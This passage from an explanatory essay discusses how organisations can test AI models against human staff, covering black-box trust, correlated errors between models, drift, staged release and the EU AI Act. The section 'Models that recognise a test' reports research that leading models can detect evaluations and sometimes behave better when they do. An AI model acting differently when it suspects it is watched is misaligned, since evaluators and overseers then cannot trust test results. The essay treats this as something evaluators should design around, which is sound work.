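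The company should then follow both groups for several months. It can count repeat contacts through any channel, complaints, corrected mistakes and later purchases. Most of these are in its own records, which cover all customers, not only those who answer a survey.

Detecting a small change in loyalty takes a lot of customers. If 90% of customers served by staff buy again, the company would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to detect a fall to 89% four times out of five. Klarna could easily do this, since 30,000 customers would account for less than 1% of the chats it received in the assistant's first month. A small shop without that many customers would have to rely on complaints and repeat contacts, or accept that it can detect only large losses.

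The test should also record how many minutes staff spend on each group, including the customers the assistant passes on to them. Commonwealth Bank could have sent half of its callers to the voice bot and the other half straight to staff during the same weeks. A rise in calls would have affected both groups equally, and the bank could have used the difference in staff time to work out how many of the 45 people it could do without.

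## What a good score cannot tell you about a black box

Suppose the insurer finds that another model makes fewer errors than its clerks at a lower total cost. The model is still a *black box*, meaning that nobody at the insurer can explain how it reaches its answers. It computes each reply from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can follow the computation well enough to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar claim.

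People who want to adopt such a model often argue like this:

1. People's reasoning is largely hidden too.
2. We trust people anyway, because of their record.
3. The model's record on the same cases is at least as good.
4. So we may trust the model as much as we trust the people.

The fourth statement could be false even if the first three are true. Two workers with identical records can differ in how well they will handle next year's claims and in how much damage their errors do.

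### Why a record can be worth more than an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. When people understand a subject poorly, relying on test results can be safer than relying on a plausible explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand may misdiagnose patients whom the more accurate model would have diagnosed correctly.

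Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a theory of when doctors may believe a system they can't inspect. Under *computational reliabilism*, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four things can show that a process is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** checks against known solutions and real data.
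- **Robustness analysis:** checks that a result does not depend on some quirk of the model.
- **A history of use:** earlier successes and failures with such systems.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgment of people who know the field.

Comparing a model with staff is a form of validation. It also gives a little evidence of robustness if the organisation tests reworded or damaged cases, but a new model has almost no history of use. An organisation that relies only on its test score therefore has less evidence than this theory requires, even though the theory is one of the more favourable to black boxes.

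Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both accept the warning and put safety first, so we can't use the system's accuracy score to decide which of them is right.

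Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept much of this in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, but question the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information, so a drug's record stays valid for longer than a model's.

### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations often don't need a black box. When the data are organised into meaningful facts, such as age and number of previous arrests, simple models tend to be about as accurate as complicated ones. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information and its formula is secret. A model with three rules,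 based on age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

Complexity also creates errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Some companies offer a second program that explains the black box's decisions. Rudin objects that this program only imitates the first. If it matches the black box 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and even when the two agree, they may have used different information. Durán and Jongsma share part of this doubt because the explaining program may itself be opaque. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an approximate explanation can still help doctors understand how a system behaves and make more accurate decisions with it. An organisation could test that by measuring its staff's performance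 with and without the explanations, as Penda did with its alerts.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. The milder rule suits language models better, because letters, contracts and consultation replies aren't structured data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' older program, which weighted individual words, was far easier to inspect than its neural network but about three to nine percentage points less accurate, depending on the code. Choosing the readable program would therefore have meant losing accuracy, whereas Rudin found no such loss in criminal justice. An office that sorts letters might find a gap of only one point and prefer the readable program, but it would have to test both to know.

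### Asking people for reasons and holding them responsible

The second premise, that we trust people because of their record, is often false. The firms in Kahneman's noise audits had no measured record for their underwriters. Organisations trust staff partly because they trained them, can ask them questions and can discipline them.

Asking people to explain their decisions has some value, even though they often invent the reasons afterwards. A clerk who says "I send anything with a solicitor's letterhead to personal injury" has revealed a rule that a supervisor can correct. A model will also give reasons, but they may not describe what it computed. It is easier to experiment on than a clerk, though, because the supervisor can change the letterhead and run the same claim through it 50 times. The results of such experiments deserve more weight than the model's explanation.

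A clerk who might be reprimanded has a reason to slow down when a claim looks odd. If a model checks the claims instead, only the people who choose and supervise it have that reason to be careful, because the model can't be reprimanded.

Air Canada tried to avoid this responsibility. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. It linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the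 airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The Air Canada case weakens the objection that nobody answers for a machine's mistakes. The company had to answer for its chatbot's mistake, and it could not expect the customer to double-check the chatbot's answer. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about doctors, who are responsible for how they use an MRI scanner even though they can't explain everything inside it. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case isn't evidence about the accuracy of language models.

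### Mistakes that nobody expects

Supervisors know from experience that clerks make mistakes when they are tired, when handwriting is bad and when two departments have similar names, so they check the claims where those mistakes are likely. Such checks may miss a model's errors.

Suppose the clerks and the model each make 100 errors, and a supervisor already rechecks the 20% of claims that look hardest. If 80 of the clerks' errors are on those claims but the model's errors are spread evenly over all claims, rechecking can catch 80 of the clerks' errors but only 20 of the model's. The existing check is therefore much less effective for the model, even though the model is as accurate as the clerks.

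Researchers have found this kind of mismatch for several years. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* describes an early study in *Nature* that found models' performance did not match people's sense of how hard a task was. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models solving a word puzzle missed easy words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although the words were clearly in their vocabulary.

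Asking the model which cases are hard may not show where it will fail. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and added an irrelevant detail to some questions. The detail lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on questions that a model had answered correctly at least half the time without it. Accuracy fell most on questions the models had rated easy. An office that had a person review only the cases its model rated difficult would have missed many of these failures.

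*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses the term *jagged competence* for strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. People's competence is also jagged. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered questions about cause and effect. Small changes in wording often led both to make mistakes, and their errors followed similar patterns, though the best models were more accurate than the people. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that models and people made much the same kinds of errors on puzzles, although the order of the material affected the models less consistently.

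A model's errors seem to resemble people's on some reasoning tasks and to differ from them on other tasks, such as spelling. An organisation can check its own task without much effort by asking a supervisor to rate how hard each test case looks before seeing the results, then comparing the error rates of the staff and the model on the cases rated easy.

### One mistake made 2,000 times

An office receives 200,000 forms a year, 2,000 of each of 100 types. Its 100 clerks each process 2,000 forms drawn at random. Each clerk misunderstands exactly one type of form, different from the other clerks'. The office is considering a model that misreads every form of one type and gets everything else right.

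| | 100 clerks | One model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 99% | 99% |
| **Errors a year** | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Errors on the worst type of form** | About 20 of 2,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| **Chance that a misread form fails again if resubmitted** | 1% | 100% |
| **Accuracy if the model's problem form grows to 10% of all forms** | 99% | 90% |

Suppose a model always gets one form wrong, and that form is the application for disability benefit. Everyone who applies for the benefit then gets a wrong answer, and asking the model again doesn't help. Clerks give a wrong answer to one applicant in 100, and a second clerk will almost certainly correct it.

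The bottom row shows that only the model's accuracy depends on the mix of forms, which is a less obvious difference. Each form has a 1% chance of reaching the one clerk who misunderstands it, so the clerks' accuracy stays at 99%. The model's errors all come from its problem form, so if a change in the law brought in ten times as many of those forms, the model would make ten times as many errors.

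*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between random error, which pushes results in no particular direction, and systematic error, which is consistent and predictable. The clerks' errors look random to the office, even though each clerk is consistent. If the office publishes statistics from the forms, the clerks' errors will make every category slightly inaccurate, while the model's errors will make one category badly wrong.

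Systematic errors can be easier to find and correct, though. In a random sample of 1,000 forms, both the clerks and the model will make about ten errors. The model's will all be on the same type of form, and anyone who lists them will notice. One correction to its instructions might then remove all 2,000 errors a year. The clerks' errors will probably involve nearly ten different types of form and look like ordinary carelessness, and the office would have to find and correct 100 separate misunderstandings. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination in hiring may similarly be easier to find and remove if one algorithm makes all the decisions.

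This advantage depends on the problem form being common enough to appear in the sample. If it makes up one form in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Real staff rarely vary as much as these 100 clerks. People trained by the same manager share mistakes. On 12 of the 40 maintenance questions described earlier, none of the nine practitioners chose the reference answer. An organisation that has several people answer each test case can count how often they make the same mistake, and so learn how much variety it would lose by switching to a model.

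### Why a second model helps less than it should

An organisation might try to restore some variety by using models from different companies. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors with each other, even when they came from different companies.

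Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found even closer agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models averaged about 75% accuracy. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of all 15 would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which one.

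Suppose a firm uses two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases, with four possible answers per case. It accepts an answer when both models agree and sends the rest to a person. If the models' errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of cases and will agree on the same wrong answer in a third of those, so about 0.3% of cases get through with an error. Now suppose the second model fails on half of the cases that defeat the first, and chooses the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The share of undetected errors becomes

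0.10 × 0.50 × 0.87 = 4.35%

or about 13 times as many. The firm would still have removed more than half of the first model's errors, but anyone who multiplied the two error rates together would be far too confident.

Some of the evidence that models make similar errors overstates the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research on other questions. But the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so two careful people working separately could also have highly correlated errors.

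In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the more general possibility that models fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who both fail the hardest exam question haven't necessarily copied from each other. When they reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for differences in question difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply and sometimes became slightly negative. But the analysis can judge difficulty only by how many models fail, so questions in a blind spot shared by all the models would also look hard. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

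When two models fail on the same cases, the second will not catch the first's errors there, whether they fail because they are alike or because the cases are hard. A firm choosing a backup needs to know whether a person would catch those errors, and it can find out by giving staff the test cases that both models got wrong.

The same concern applies across a whole industry. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the theory of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many organisations rely on the same system, to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left 0.3% without one (0.75²⁰), but they are a poor ideal, since an unqualified applicant ought to be rejected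 everywhere.

Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. They are more concerned about the loss of varied judgment, because several independent assessments can together be better than any one of them. Their argument about jobs is weaker for loans or insurance, where a firm can turn down as many customers as it likes. If one company wrongly refuses a customer, the customer can normally try another, but this doesn't help if all the companies use models that make the same mistake.

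### When the cases change

Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate the danger for patients with that postcode. Some may have unnecessary surgery, and hardly anyone will notice, because their recovery will seem to show that the surgery worked.

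The cases a system receives can gradually become different from those it was tested on, which is called *drift*. New equipment can cause it, as can new circumstances. Rudin cites an X-ray system that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The system could score well in a hospital that used portable machines for its sickest patients and fail in one that didn't. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer advice system, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

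Law changes too. One of the Colombian questions depended on a court ruling from 2024, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Manrique and colleagues attribute the failures to the ruling being newer than the models' training data. The models had no internet access, so a product that could search for new rulings might have done better.

Clerks' knowledge also goes out of date, but they usually hear about changes through a memo, a customer complaint or a colleague who mentions that the travel department has moved. A model's answers will reflect the move only if someone adds it to the instructions or documents the model receives. An organisation that replaces its clerks therefore has to assign someone to notice such changes, which the clerks did without being asked.

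### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use. The models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested, and sometimes behave better when they do. Most of this evidence concerns safety and honesty, so it does little to show whether suspecting a test would make a model sort letters more accurately.

Staff do the same thing, which is why the insurer hid its test claims in the ordinary queue. It can take the same precaution with the model by using real documents in their usual format, with no mention of an evaluation. If the model scored 93% in the test but is later right on only 88% of 1,000 live claims that experts have checked, the insurer can run those claims again in the format of the original test. If accuracy rises to 93%, something about the format affects the model's accuracy. If it stays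 at 88%, the claims themselves have probably become harder.

A test can also differ from the job in ways unrelated to recognition. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmark scores reflect features of the test environment as well as the model's ability. Scores can be too high because the questions were in the training data, or too low because of a technical fault unrelated to the task. A firm that tests on its own unpublished records avoids most of the first problem, but technical faults can still lower the score.

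### What a comparison settles and what it leaves open

A comparison with staff can give a good estimate of how many errors the model makes on average in cases like those in the sample. Adding cases makes the estimate more precise and reduces doubt about rare errors, though slowly, as the rule of three shows. It also reveals clusters of errors, if someone reads the errors instead of just counting them.

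A model with a good score still carries black-box uncertainty, which is doubt about how it will handle inputs unlike any that the organisation has tried, such as a form that the insurer introduces next March.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about much graver dangers, such as help with weapons. It finds that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks, and that unexpected limitations often emerge only after release. Nobody can fully guarantee how a new clerk will behave either, but the clerk resembles thousands of earlier ones, and organisations have decades of experience with what clerks do at their worst.

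### Releasing the model in stages

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as still not stable and reliable enough in complex real-world tasks. An organisation can limit the damage by giving the model a small share of the work at first. If the insurer starts with 5% of claims for a month, the model will route about 830, and staff can check them all.

However, a small release provides little evidence about rare cases. In that month, the model would receive only one or two sets of court papers, which limits how many it can misroute but is too few to show the insurer how well it handles them. The insurer can leave court papers with the clerks until the model passes a separate test on them, while giving the model a larger share of ordinary claims.

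After that, the insurer should keep checking a random sample. Suppose experts check 100 live claims a week and the model's usual error rate is 7%. In four weeks they would expect to find 28 errors, typically give or take about five by chance. If they found 48, the insurer could be confident that something had changed. The same sample would probably miss a new failure that affects one form in 1,000, which is more likely to surface through complaints.

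The insurer can also monitor incoming claims without knowing the right answers. If a type of form that used to make up 1% of claims reaches 3%, or a new form appears, someone should test the model on it before errors accumulate. In the example with 100 form types, the office would have had warning of the fall from 99% to 90%.

### Looking inside

An evaluator with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs. One with *white-box access* can also examine the model's internal numbers, see how they change between inputs, and retrain the model slightly to see whether hidden behaviour emerges. Documents about the training data and the developer's own tests can be just as useful. An insurer, for example, would like to know whether the developer had ever tested the model on British court forms.

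Most customers of a commercial model see only its outputs and whatever the developer publishes. A firm that runs an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, can keep it from changing and can inspect it, though few insurers employ anyone who could learn much from doing so.

Even specialists can't yet reliably predict a model's behavior by examining its internals. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* examined a network trained on an artificial task with two known steps, the first of which was to compute five sums. Researchers could read the sums from inside the network even when it had not computed them exactly. The network could also compute the sums but fail to use them in its answer, or lose them in further training. Although the researchers knew exactly what to look for, errors in the sums explained only part of the network's failures. In a large system, the paper notes,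 people rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires.

Finding that the insurer's model internally distinguishes court papers from other letters would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the distinction every time it picks a department. At present, inspection is more useful for suggesting what to test. An engineer who discovers that a model responds strongly to letterheads can create 200 claims with misleading ones and count the errors. With the X-ray system, someone who noticed the word "portable" could have covered it up and measured accuracy again.

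### What the law asks for

Matching the staff's accuracy is not a general legal standard. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It doesn't define "appropriate" or mention human performance. A model could be as accurate as the staff and still fail the robustness requirement because it can't cope with faulty inputs. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Organisations that use the system must, among other duties, monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it.

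The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. Routing motor claims would probably not count. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses like those above, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU's data protection law applies more widely. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rudin points out that the law doesn't clearly require an explanation of such a decision to accurately describe what the system computed.

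Ordinary negligence law can also matter. In Moffatt's case against Air Canada, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. An airline that had compared its chatbot's accuracy with its staff's, and kept checking it, would have had some evidence of care. A good average score might still not have been enough, because Moffatt's claim concerned a single wrong answer.
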